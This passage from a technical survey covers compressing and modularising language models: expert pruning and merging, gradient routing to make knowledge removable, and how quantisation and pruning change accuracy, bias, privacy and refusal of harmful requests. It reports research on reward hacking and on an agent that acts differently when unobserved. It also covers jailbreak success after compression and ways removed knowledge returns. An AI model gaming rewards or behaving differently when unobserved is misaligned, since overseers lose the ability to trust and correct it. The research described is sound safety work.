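Because memory is the main constraint, engineers look for experts they can delete. One simple method is to delete those the router selects least often. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) tried this on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a programming model, in *REAP the Experts*. Deleting half of the experts reduced the model's average score on code-writing tests from 63.6% to 1.0%.

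Their own method, REAP, measures how much an expert contributes when the router does choose it:

score = average of (gate × length of the expert's output vector), over the calibration tokens that use the expert

The gate is the weight that the router gives the expert's output. Suppose one expert handles 1,000 calibration tokens, with a gate of 0.1 and outputs of length 2, while another handles 20 tokens, with a gate of 0.5 and outputs of length 4. Deleting the least-used expert would remove the second. REAP gives them scores of 0.2 and 2, so it removes the first instead. When Lasby and colleagues used REAP to delete half the experts of Qwen3-Coder-480B, the model still scored 61.9%.

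### Why merging experts causes errors

Engineers can also merge similar experts by averaging their weights instead of deleting some of them. In the methods that Lasby and colleagues analysed, the router then multiplies the merged expert's output by the sum of the original experts' gate values. They argue that this prevents the router from controlling the original experts independently.

For example, suppose the router gives experts A and B gates of 0.4 and 0.1 for tokens of code, and 0.1 and 0.4 for an equal number of tokens of prose. The merged expert has a gate of 0.5 in both cases. If it weights A and B equally, it contributes 0.25 of each, so its output is wrong by 0.15 times the difference between A and B on every token. No other fixed mixture gives a smaller average squared error. In general, the error is larger when the router varies the mixture more and when the experts differ more.

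Deleting an expert causes errors only on tokens that would have used it, and the router can still control the remaining experts separately. But those errors may be larger than the ones from merging, so this doesn't prove that deletion is better. Lasby and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is best in every case. Their derivation also treats the merged expert's output as an average of the two original outputs, but averaging the weights only approximates this.

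Their experiments favour deletion for tasks that require writing. They removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B without any further training:

| Test | Original | REAP (deletes) | M-SMoE (merges) | HC-SMoE (merges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 55.8% | 54.1% | 39.7% | 36.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 85.7% | 83.1% | 72.8% |
| Creative writing | 81.1% | 71.8% | 72.5% | 0.8% |
| Multiple choice | 72.1% | 50.3% | 45.1% | 54.2% |

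HC-SMoE did best on multiple-choice tests, where a model only has to rank given answers. Earlier studies that favoured merging had relied on such tests. REAP lost 22 points on them, so the experts it deleted were not redundant in general. The results also depended heavily on the calibration data. The results for code come from models calibrated on code. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on general web text instead, accuracy on code collapsed, and several compressed models could no longer write anything coherent.

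### Deletion and merging on a company's own tasks

REAM, a newer merging method, uses REAP's scores to choose which experts to keep, then averages each of the others into a similar one that stays, without summing the gates. Its developers found that it performed about as well as REAP on academic benchmarks.

Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, compared REAP and REAM on five tasks from Hostinger, the web-hosting company where they work. Three tasks need short answers, such as a product category. The other two are writing descriptions of web domains and producing complete marketing emails in HTML. They compressed Qwen3-30B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and tested each version on 2,000 requests per task. REAP was significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons, and REAM in two.

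| Share of the original score kept | REAP, 25% removed | REAM, 25% removed | REAP, 50% removed | REAM, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, short answers | 101.5% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, writing | 93.6% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 51.8% |
| Nemotron, short answers | 96.0% | 89.1% | 79.9% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron, writing | 95.9% | 51.6% | 42.8% | 28.5% |

Most of the lost score on emails came from broken formatting: invalid data files, layouts too wide for a phone, and answers that repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. The emails that met the format rules were nearly as good as before. Qwen3-30B with half its experts merged wrote almost twice as many tokens on this task as the original model, which would cancel part of the saving. In the domain descriptions, compressed models often copied the English phrase "This domain" from the prompt and then continued in the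 requested language. This happened in 3.3% of the original Qwen3-30B's non-English answers, 11.5% after REAP removed a quarter of the experts, and 39.6% after REAM did.

The study is limited because Rasymas and Kvedaras compressed each model only once per setting, used their own adaptation of REAM's code, and can't release the data. They also relaxed two of the company's format rules for emails, although REAP's lead was larger under the original rules. The original Nemotron scored only 12.8 out of 100 on emails, so its percentages for writing are unreliable. Because REAM doesn't sum the gates, the results don't directly test the argument about router control, but they suggest that averaging experts causes damage even without that problem.

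### Few experts per token, many per text

Using few experts at a time doesn't make a model modular in the sense that engineers can remove a part with little effect on the rest. An ordinary mixture of experts may send each token to a different set of eight experts, so a page of algebra can end up using nearly all of them.

Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary mixture of experts on a trillion tokens and tested whether they could extract the experts for one subject. They divided MMLU and a harder version of it into subjects such as physics and history, and for each subject kept the experts that the router used most on a few sample questions. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they kept 25% of the experts and by about 15 when they kept 12.5%. The full model scored 42.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a loss of 15 points leaves it barely better than guessing. A more elaborate way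 of choosing experts didn't solve the problem.

The reason seems to be that the experts in the ordinary mixture specialise in types of word. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts they used, the groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions or proper names. Text on every subject contains prepositions, so an engineer can't remove the experts that handle them. REAP's good results on code don't contradict this, because it kept at least half of the experts and Qwen3-30B's score on multiple-choice questions still fell sharply.

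### EMO: one pool of experts per document

EMO trains experts to form groups that work on their own. Wang and colleagues observe that the tokens of one document usually belong to the same subject. For each training document, they average the router's probabilities over all its tokens and take the *d* experts with the highest averages as the document's pool. They set the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescale the rest. The router then selects eight experts for each token from the pool as usual. If the pool has 32 experts, a document about algebra is limited to those 32, while a document about cookery can use a different 32. The documents don't need to be labelled by subject.

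This rule conflicts with the usual load-balancing loss. Training software often calculates that loss over only a few documents at a time, so the loss pushes each document's tokens to spread over all the experts, while the rule restricts them to a small shared pool. The conflict made training unstable, and calculating the loss over many more documents solved the problem. Documents about algebra and cookery can then use different pools, provided that all the documents together use the experts about equally.

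A model trained with a single pool size worked poorly with any other, so Wang and colleagues chose a random size for each document, from eight to all 127 routed experts.

EMO lost only about 1 point when reduced to 25% of its experts for a subject, and about 3 points at 12.5%. Experts hold nearly all the weights, so keeping a quarter of the experts cuts memory use from 28 GB to 7–8 GB. Five sample questions were enough to choose which experts to keep. In a smaller experiment, 32 experts taken from EMO matched or beat a 32-expert model trained from scratch.

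The full model pays a small price on most tests:

| Test | Ordinary mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| MMLU | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3% | 18.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9% | 12.0% |

Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matching, which is fair for MMLU, but EMO is slightly worse on the other four rows, with the largest relative loss in mathematics. Both models are weak by current standards, so it is uncertain whether the method would preserve the harder skills of a much larger model.

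EMO's groups of tokens correspond to topics such as health, US politics and film reviews, although this alone doesn't show what any single expert computes. To test replacing a module, Wang and colleagues also trained a 32-expert subset further on its own and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but it didn't do as well as the subset alone.

### Choosing the domains in advance

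Branch-Train-MiX (2024) and FlexOlmo (2025) assign subjects to experts before training. As Wang and colleagues describe them, developers divide the training data into domains such as mathematics and code, train a separate expert on each, and combine the experts into one mixture. Each expert can then work without the others. However, the developers must label the data, and many documents don't fit neatly into one domain. The domains are also fixed, so a user with a new kind of task may find that no expert suits it. Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on FlexOlmo, argue that this restriction makes the whole model weaker.

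An earlier design, DEMix, gives each domain its own expert and has no part that all domains share. This works badly when a domain has little data, because its expert has to learn basic language from that data alone.

Adapters are small additions to a finished model. In the most common kind, LoRA, engineers freeze a weight matrix *W* and train two thin matrices *A* and *B*, so the layer computes *Wx* + *BAx* instead of *Wx*. The thin matrices add to *W* rather than replacing it, as they would in low-rank factorisation. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the number in *W*. A company can therefore keep one large model in memory and switch between many adapters.

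Adapters are modular by construction, because removing one restores the original model exactly. For the same reason, removing an adapter can't remove knowledge or abilities the original model already had. To make a dangerous ability removable, developers would have to keep it out of the base model and train it only into the adapter. Small adapters may also be unable to store as much as a model learns in its initial training.

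### Gradient routing

Gradient routing lets developers choose which part of a model learns from which data. Normally, every training example changes nearly all the weights. Gradient routing sets some of the gradients to zero, depending on the example. The model still uses all its parts to make its prediction, but the example changes only the part the developers reserved for it. After training, they can delete that part.

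In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the images. They let the digits 0 to 4 train only the first 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. A second network, given only the last 16 numbers, learned to reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for every other digit.

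They then trained a language model so that the word "California" could affect only one entry of the residual stream in most layers. Afterwards, the words most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed none of them. They call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part has learned something useful for related text, it helps to predict that text too. This leaves smaller errors to correct, so training does less to teach the rest of the model the same thing.

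Absorption matters because developers can rarely label everything they want to remove. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of forests from a small model trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons, routed stories containing words such as "tree" to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When some of these stories had no label, the method removed more of this knowledge than data filtering did. Data filtering trains a new model without the labelled stories, but that model still learns from the unlabelled ones. However, gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as more text was routed.

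With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Cloud and colleagues also tested RMU, which alters a trained model to corrupt its representations of the unwanted text. RMU initially removed the most, but training on just 64 forest stories undid most of its effect. Gradient routing was about as resistant as RMU once the comparison allowed for the general damage it had caused.

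#### Virology and a game with hidden rewards

In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. A short round of training on web text repaired most of the general damage. They then retrained the model on two biology documents to see how easily the knowledge would return. The loss on biology text stayed 0.18 above its original level, a modest increase but larger than the 0.03 for web text. The result was almost the same when they left the 20 words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than its knowledge of those words.

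They also applied the method to an agent moving around a small grid towards one of two targets, a diamond or a ghost. They wanted it to reach the diamond but could see which target it had reached in only some games, and the agent could tell which targets they could see. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when they could see it and to go to a nearby ghost when they couldn't. With gradient routing, they instead trained one expert on the observed diamonds and another on the observed ghosts. Using only the diamond expert, the agent did about as well with 5% of targets visible as agents trained by other methods did with 30%.

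### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces selective gradient masking, a less damaging version of the method. The original blocks gradients at a layer's activations, which also disturbs the updates of earlier layers. The new version calculates all the gradients normally, then discards those for weights outside the reserved part.

It treats three kinds of training text differently:

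| Training text | Parts used for the prediction | Parts updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as safe | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The safe text teaches the rest of the model to work without the reserved part, so deleting it later does less harm.

Shilov and colleagues tested absorption by training small models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After the removable part was deleted, the model's remaining Spanish ability matched what an ordinary model would gain from 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled total. This leakage decreased as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

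They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The part reserved for biology was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. For the same loss on general topics, the method removed more biology than filtering out the biology articles, even when articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science were filtered out as well. The model learned general topics slightly more slowly, which was equivalent to losing 5% to 6% of the training computation.

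To test resistance, they trained each model on biology again until it matched an ordinary model:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The masked model was also slightly worse overall, which may explain part of its slower recovery. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model of similar overall quality, the two recovered at about the same pace towards the end. Someone could also bypass the removal by putting the missing information in the prompt. The models were too small to be tested for dangerous abilities, so these results measure only how well the models predict text.

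### Several removable modules in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method for giving different users different abilities without training a separate model for each group. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might get virology abilities that the public would not. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward layer. The layer's output is the sum of the outputs of its main part and its active modules. Developers choose which modules to switch on, whereas a mixture of experts uses a learned router.

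When the training text is about virology, the main part and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but in the main experiment the main part learns from it only half the time. Stopping the main part from learning from this text at all would isolate the subject better, but the model would learn the subject less well. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the main part learns to work with or without it.

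They trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored each version by comparing its loss with that of an ordinary model at different points in its training. A score of 0.6 means the version predicts a subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. GRAM performed about as well as separately filtered models, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. Training five filtered models took five times as much computation as training GRAM.

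These scores also show that a model keeps some ability on a removed topic. In an experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.61 on one removed topic, and a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65. General knowledge of language carries over, so no method of this kind can bring the score near zero. Roland and colleagues trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew.

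They also compared GRAM with LoRA adapters trained on top of a model that had seen only general text. When all the training text was labelled, the adapters did about as well as GRAM in what they removed and in how well the removal withstood retraining. Several GRAM modules worked well together, but switching on several adapters at once worsened performance on each subject. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, whose main models had learned from the unlabelled text.

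The retraining test used only about half a million tokens, far fewer than the 13 to 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment, so it simulates a weak attacker. Roland and colleagues ran their largest models only once, and one result at 5 billion parameters didn't fit the trend. They also didn't test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Gradient routing has since been applied again to reinforcement learning, where a model may learn to earn rewards without doing the intended task (reward hacking). *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a method that directs reward hacking into a removable adapter, and reports less of it after the adapter is removed than with the other methods tested.

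Some abilities may be impossible to separate in any of these ways. Making a vaccine and making a biological weapon require much of the same knowledge. If developers route all of that knowledge to a removable module, the public version loses the useful part too. If they route only the most dangerous part, a user may be able to use what remains to work out what was removed.

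## What compression does to accuracy, robustness and safety

Compression can remove abilities by accident, whereas gradient routing removes them deliberately. The accidental losses are hard to identify because developers usually test a compression method on their own selection of models and benchmarks. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) made a broader comparison of seven techniques on more than 40 datasets, mostly with compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

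### Seven techniques on the same models

These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with test scores in percent:

| Version | Size on disk | General knowledge (MMLU) | MMLU in several languages | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0 GB | 61.4 | 56.0 | 76.8 | 28.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | 5.4 GB | 61.2 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 28.3 |
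| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 5.4 GB | 61.4 | 49.3 | 71.6 | 25.3 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit weights and activations | 8.5 GB | 58.8 | 51.5 | 73.1 | 27.3 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 15.0 GB | 48.3 | 46.3 | 36.9 | 25.0 |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 15.0 GB | 40.6 | 40.7 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| Minitron-Width, pruned and distilled | 8.5 GB | 58.0 | 42.5 | 51.6 | 12.7 |
| Minitron-Depth, pruned and distilled | 8.5 GB | 60.9 | 42.8 | 30.0 | 14.0 |

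Quantised models stayed closest to the original on most tests, but the methods did not compress the model equally. Storing weights at 4 bits instead of 16 removes 75% of their bits, while SparseGPT and Wanda removed 50% of the weights. On disk, the 4-bit models are 64% smaller than the original rather than 75%, probably because the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back stay at 16 bits. The pruned models are no smaller than the original, because the software stores each zero as a 16-bit number. Engineers would have to prune well over half the weights to match the 4-bit models in size, so a comparison at equal size would probably widen quantisation's lead.

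A smaller file did not always make the model faster. With 1,024-token prompts and 16-token answers, the AWQ model processed 8% fewer tokens per second than the original, although its latency (the time it takes to return an answer) fell by 31%. Long prompts and short answers put 4-bit weights at a disadvantage, because these weights speed up writing an answer more than reading a prompt. Minitron-Width processed 65% more tokens per second, but von Rad and colleagues estimate that it took 120 hours on about 256 chips to produce, compared with 17 minutes for the AWQ model. Pruning with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern made the model 72% faster but cut its GSM8K score to 4.4%.

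### Why knowledge tests hide the losses

Minitron-Depth, which has half the original model's layers, scored only half a point lower than the original on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but more than 60% lower on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths. Someone who ran only the first test would have concluded that removing the layers did almost no harm.

Part of the reason is that guessing raises scores on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses scores 25% on MMLU, so the Wanda model's 40.6% is 66% of the original's score but only 43% of the original's margin over guessing. On GPQA, a science test with four options, the same model scored 23.3%, slightly worse than guessing. By the formula that von Rad and colleagues use, it still kept 70% of the original's 33.3%. Guessing doesn't raise GSM8K scores in this way, because the model has to write out a solution and arrive at the right number.

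Errors also accumulate over several steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a ten-step solution correctly about 90% of the time. If compression lowers the accuracy of each step to 95%, that falls to about 60%. On single-step questions, the same compression would lower accuracy by only four points. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that developers' testing habits contribute too. Developers have long checked their methods on MMLU and similar tests, so the methods still in use are the ones that do well on those tests.

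Testing a compressed model only in English can miss losses in other languages. GPTQ left Llama's score on the English MMLU unchanged but lowered its score on the multilingual version by almost seven points. Von Rad and colleagues found no consistent extra loss in languages with little training data. However, the uncompressed model scored only 35% in Yoruba and 44% in Swahili, so those scores had less room to fall.

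Both Minitron models scored less than half as high as the original model on following instructions. Von Rad and colleagues don't say whether these models had any chat training after distillation. If they had none, that would explain some of the drop.

Qwen-2.5-7B lost less accuracy when compressed, but it still lost more on harder problems. Pruning half its weights with Wanda lowered its score from 86.7% to 75.8% on GSM8K and from 75.6% to 42.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The 4-bit AWQ version scored 86.6% on GSM8K and 72.2% on MATH-500. Low-Rank Clone, the distillation method that builds a student's weights from all of the teacher's, produced a model that scored 64.3% and 15.8%.

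Small models generally lost the most accuracy. Wanda reduced the GSM8K score of Qwen3-0.6B from 41.3% to 4.8%, but that of Qwen3-14B only from 89.3% to 79.0%. AWQ reduced the scores to 30.1% and 87.5%. The 32-billion-parameter model was an exception, falling from 71.7% to 0.8% with SparseGPT. Its uncompressed version also scored well below the 14-billion-parameter model, so there may have been a problem with the test.

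### How far calibration data helps

SparseGPT and Wanda normally use general web text to decide which weights matter. Von Rad and colleagues replaced this text with problems from GSM8K, another mathematics collection and a science test. This raised the GSM8K score of the Llama model pruned with SparseGPT from 36.9% to 55.0%, and its MMLU score from 48.3% to 56.9%. Calibrating on problems from the same collection as the test probably inflated the GSM8K score, but the improvement on MMLU suggests a wider benefit. The pruned model still scored more than 20 points below the original in mathematics.

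The same change did not reliably help 4-bit quantisation. With AWQ, Llama's GSM8K score rose from 73.3% to 77.9%, but Qwen's fell from 86.6% to 84.5%. Qwen also lost 25 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. Lian and colleagues' results with GPTQ showed that calibration text can matter much more at 3 bits.

### What an unchanged average can hide

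A model can keep the same accuracy while many of its answers change. Suppose it answers 100 questions before and after compression:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| **Wrong before** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total after** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

*Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) reported that quantised models changed many individual answers while their accuracy stayed almost the same. For example, a model could score 80% both before and after compression even though 10% of its answers had flipped between right and wrong.

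Flips do more harm when the new errors fall on one kind of question. If ten of the 100 questions are in Swahili and the original model gets eight of them right, five new errors on those questions would leave the compressed model with 30% accuracy in Swahili, down from 80%. Its overall accuracy would still be 80%. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruning image classifiers hardly changed their overall accuracy, but that the losses fell mainly on a small number of unusual images. One plausible cause is that pruning methods are designed to keep the average error low, and a weight that matters only for rare inputs has little effect on that average.

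Later work shows that some flips occur even when compression barely changes the model. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on harmful requests. Two of the models, when rerun with their original weights, gave exactly the same replies. Versions with 8-bit weights predicted reference text almost as well as the originals, but only 7% to 35% of their replies were identical to the originals' replies. At 8 bits, an automatic judge changed its verdict on whether the model had complied for 3% to 10% of the requests, although the overall rate of compliance hardly changed. At 4 bits, 8% to 19% of the verdicts changed. A tiny rounding error can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs. A count of flips is therefore hard to interpret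 without the count for a nearly lossless version.

### Stereotyped answers

Flips can also go mostly in one direction. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, used 12,148 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, that the accompanying text does not contain enough information to answer. For example, a text might mention a grandfather and a grandson and then ask which of them struggled with a phone. The correct answer is that one cannot tell. They asked each question five times at each of five levels of precision, then looked at the questions on which the original had never given the stereotyped answer:

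| Model | New stereotyped answers at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | At 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

A question counts as newly stereotyped if even one of its five answers is stereotyped, so chance alone would produce some cases. The 8-bit column roughly indicates how many, and the 4-bit figures are well above it. Perplexity did not predict the damage well, because Mistral's perplexity rose least but its answers changed most at 4 bits.

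Some answers also improved. On questions where the original always gave the stereotyped answer, the 3-bit models did so only 71% of the time. But far more questions started without stereotyped answers, so the overall share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. The share of answers saying that one cannot tell fell from 76% to 63%.

Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, got different results with a larger and newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. Its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions stayed near 97% even when its weights averaged 1.13 bits. Ferrara notes that the model may have seen similar questions in training and learned to recognise the test. He therefore also gave the model open-ended requests in eight languages that left room for stereotypes, and had other models judge the answers:

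| Judge | About 5 bits per weight | About 3 bits | About 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, from the same family as the tested model | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, from another company | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |

Compression nearly doubled the share of stereotyped answers according to the first judge, but the second judge found a high share throughout and little change, so Ferrara treats the increase as provisional. The robust finding is that a model can do well on multiple-choice questions about bias and still write stereotypes in about a quarter of its open-ended answers, which is as much a weakness of the multiple-choice test as an effect of compression. Having the model reason before answering roughly halved the bias in Qwen but made no difference in Google's Gemma.

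Pruning can reduce one kind of bias while worsening another. Rath and Maliakkal describe earlier studies in which pruned models produced toxic output less often, probably because they wrote worse in general, but treated some social groups less well.

### Robustness and privacy

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Junyuan Hong and colleagues, 2024), an early broad study of these effects, found that 4-bit quantisation largely preserved the original model's trustworthiness, including its robustness, privacy and fairness, whereas pruning half the weights significantly damaged it. Moderate quantisation improved some ethics and fairness scores, but quantisation to 3 bits was harmful.

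Von Rad and colleagues found a similar pattern for robustness to noisy and unfamiliar inputs. Llama reached 97% of its original score after compression with GPTQ and 84% with Wanda, while Qwen reached 103% and 97%. Across all the compressed models they compared, robustness closely followed general ability, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Low-rank factorisation appears to do better still. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) compressed Llama-2-13B with three methods based on the singular value decomposition. They tested the models on adversarial text, which contains small changes meant to mislead a model without changing the correct answer. In the version published in 2026, Asante and colleagues conclude that low-rank compression generally improves robustness to such text.

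This conclusion is doubtful because they measured robustness as the drop in accuracy from ordinary to adversarial text, so a model that already fails on ordinary text can look robust. On a test of classifying text as positive or negative, the most robust version by this measure had 30% of its weights and scored 2.4% on ordinary text and 6.0% on adversarial text, when guessing would give about 50%.

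Milder compression provides better evidence. A version that kept 70% of the weights scored 90.2% on ordinary text and 74.8% on adversarial text. The preprint gives two sets of scores for the original model, 52.0% and 26.2% in a table but 92.9% and 74.1% in the body. If the scores in the body are right, the compressed model was about as accurate as the original on adversarial text and slightly less accurate on ordinary text.

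In tests by Asante and colleagues, removing half of a model's weights made it less likely to reveal private details from its training data but more likely to reveal those in the conversation. When given part of an email thread that it had probably seen in training, the original model reproduced all or part of a private address in about 4% of cases. The compressed versions did so in less than 0.4%, presumably because they had lost memorised details. When the private details were in the conversation, the compressed versions revealed them in 42% to 57% of cases, compared with 5.7% for the original. Fewer refusals explain little of this increase, since the original had refused only 2.4% of the time. The tests used a version of Llama 2 without chat training, so a chat model might behave differently.

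### Refusal of harmful requests

A compressed model that keeps its general abilities may still refuse fewer harmful requests. In tests by von Rad and colleagues, the original Llama refused 87% of requests for help with misuse, while Minitron-Width refused only 36%. The automatic judge's ratings matched a human's on all 13 answers checked, so this result is fairly reliable, although missing chat training could again be part of the cause. Llama pruned with Wanda still refused 78% of the requests, despite losing three quarters of its mathematics score.

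Von Rad and colleagues' results for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) are much less reliable. GPTQ lowered Llama's resistance from 87% to 37%, while AWQ lowered it only to 78%. Wanda raised it to 91% in Llama but lowered it to 35% in Qwen. But the judge was right about only eight of the 13 answers a human checked. Both original models also scored exactly 86.97%, and three compressed Qwen models all scored exactly 35.00%, which is unlikely with 1,300 prompts. The study found no correlation between general ability and safety after compression (−0.04), but errors in these labels could hide a real correlation.

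Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested whether quantisation is more dangerous at higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random. They compared nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures, using six other models to judge about 322,000 responses. With 4-bit AWQ, harmful prompts succeeded no more often than before quantisation in seven of the nine models. SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, deteriorated most clearly, with the success rate rising from 18.5% to 36.0%. High temperatures made the decisions of vulnerable models much less stable, so a single test run can mislead even if the average refusal rate is unchanged. Quantisation did not systematically add to this instability.

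Other groups found larger effects. According to Kaya, Kadadekar (2026) reported in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* that refusal rates changed by up to 57 percentage points with AWQ, GPTQ and some 2- and 3-bit formats. No model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points in Q4_K_M, a popular format for running models on personal computers.

Kaya proposed an explanation for such differences and tested it. Quantisation adds a particular rounding error to every weight. If any disturbance of that size weakened refusals, random errors of the same size should have the same effect. Kaya therefore made versions with the real error, with its sign reversed, and with shuffled or random errors. Qwen2.5-3B had to continue replies that had already begun to comply with harmful requests, while Llama-3.2-3B received jailbreak prompts. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies,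 in percentage points:

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| The same error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4-bit AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Ordinary 4-bit rounding made one model more compliant and the other less, and reversing the error appeared to reverse both effects. Random errors had almost no effect on average, though individual ones changed Llama's compliance by up to 7 points in either direction. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the specific rounding error, which is different for every model and quantisation method. Half the rounding error was enough to make Llama 5.8 points less compliant, but it hardly changed how well the model predicted text, so a perplexity test would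 probably have missed the drop in compliance.

Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so its lower compliance doesn't mean that it became safer. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test. All three models are small, and Kaya generated the responses without random sampling, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to larger models in normal use.

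### Why the studies disagree

The choice of judge can change the size of a measured effect, and even whether one appears. In Kaya's experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies rose by 6.2 points according to the automatic judge and by 19.4 points (with a wide margin of error, 6 to 33) according to Kaya's own labels. Most replies were cut off at the length limit, and the judge tended not to flag those that had only begun to comply. Kaya was the only human labeller, so the larger figure isn't necessarily right.

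Bit-width labels can be misleading too. Ferrara measured a "2-bit" version of Qwen3.6-27B at 2.79 bits per weight and a "4-bit" version at 5.24, because these formats keep sensitive parts at higher precision. Rath and Maliakkal used a simpler format that treats the weights more uniformly, which may help explain why they found clear damage at 3 bits while Ferrara's BBQ scores stayed flat. However, Ferrara's model was also newer and about four times as large as their largest. Calibration matters as well. In Kaya's tests, AWQ and ordinary rounding had very different effects on Llama at the same number of bits.

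Some losses nevertheless recur. Multi-step reasoning deteriorates before general knowledge in both von Rad and colleagues' comparison and Liu and colleagues' tests of quantised reasoning models, and in the latter the hardest mathematics suffered most. The same compression harms small models more than large ones. Quantising to 3 bits or pruning half the weights often does serious damage, while 8-bit quantisation rarely does. The studies disagree on whether 4-bit quantisation increases or decreases refusals, and a result for one quantised version of a model may not hold for another version of the same model.

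## Whether a compressed copy works like the original inside

Researchers usually study a model's internals at full precision, but the copy people use may have 4-bit weights or half the layers. If certain attention heads carry out a task in the original, the compressed copy may use the same heads, reach the same answers in another way, or lose the ability. Benchmark scores can reveal a lost ability, but not whether a copy that still succeeds does so in the same way. Few researchers have looked inside compressed models to find out. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes this kind of work on quantised models as preliminary.

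### The indirect-object task

Much of the evidence about circuits comes from one small task, called indirect object identification. A model receives the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers score the model by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary", so a positive score means the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

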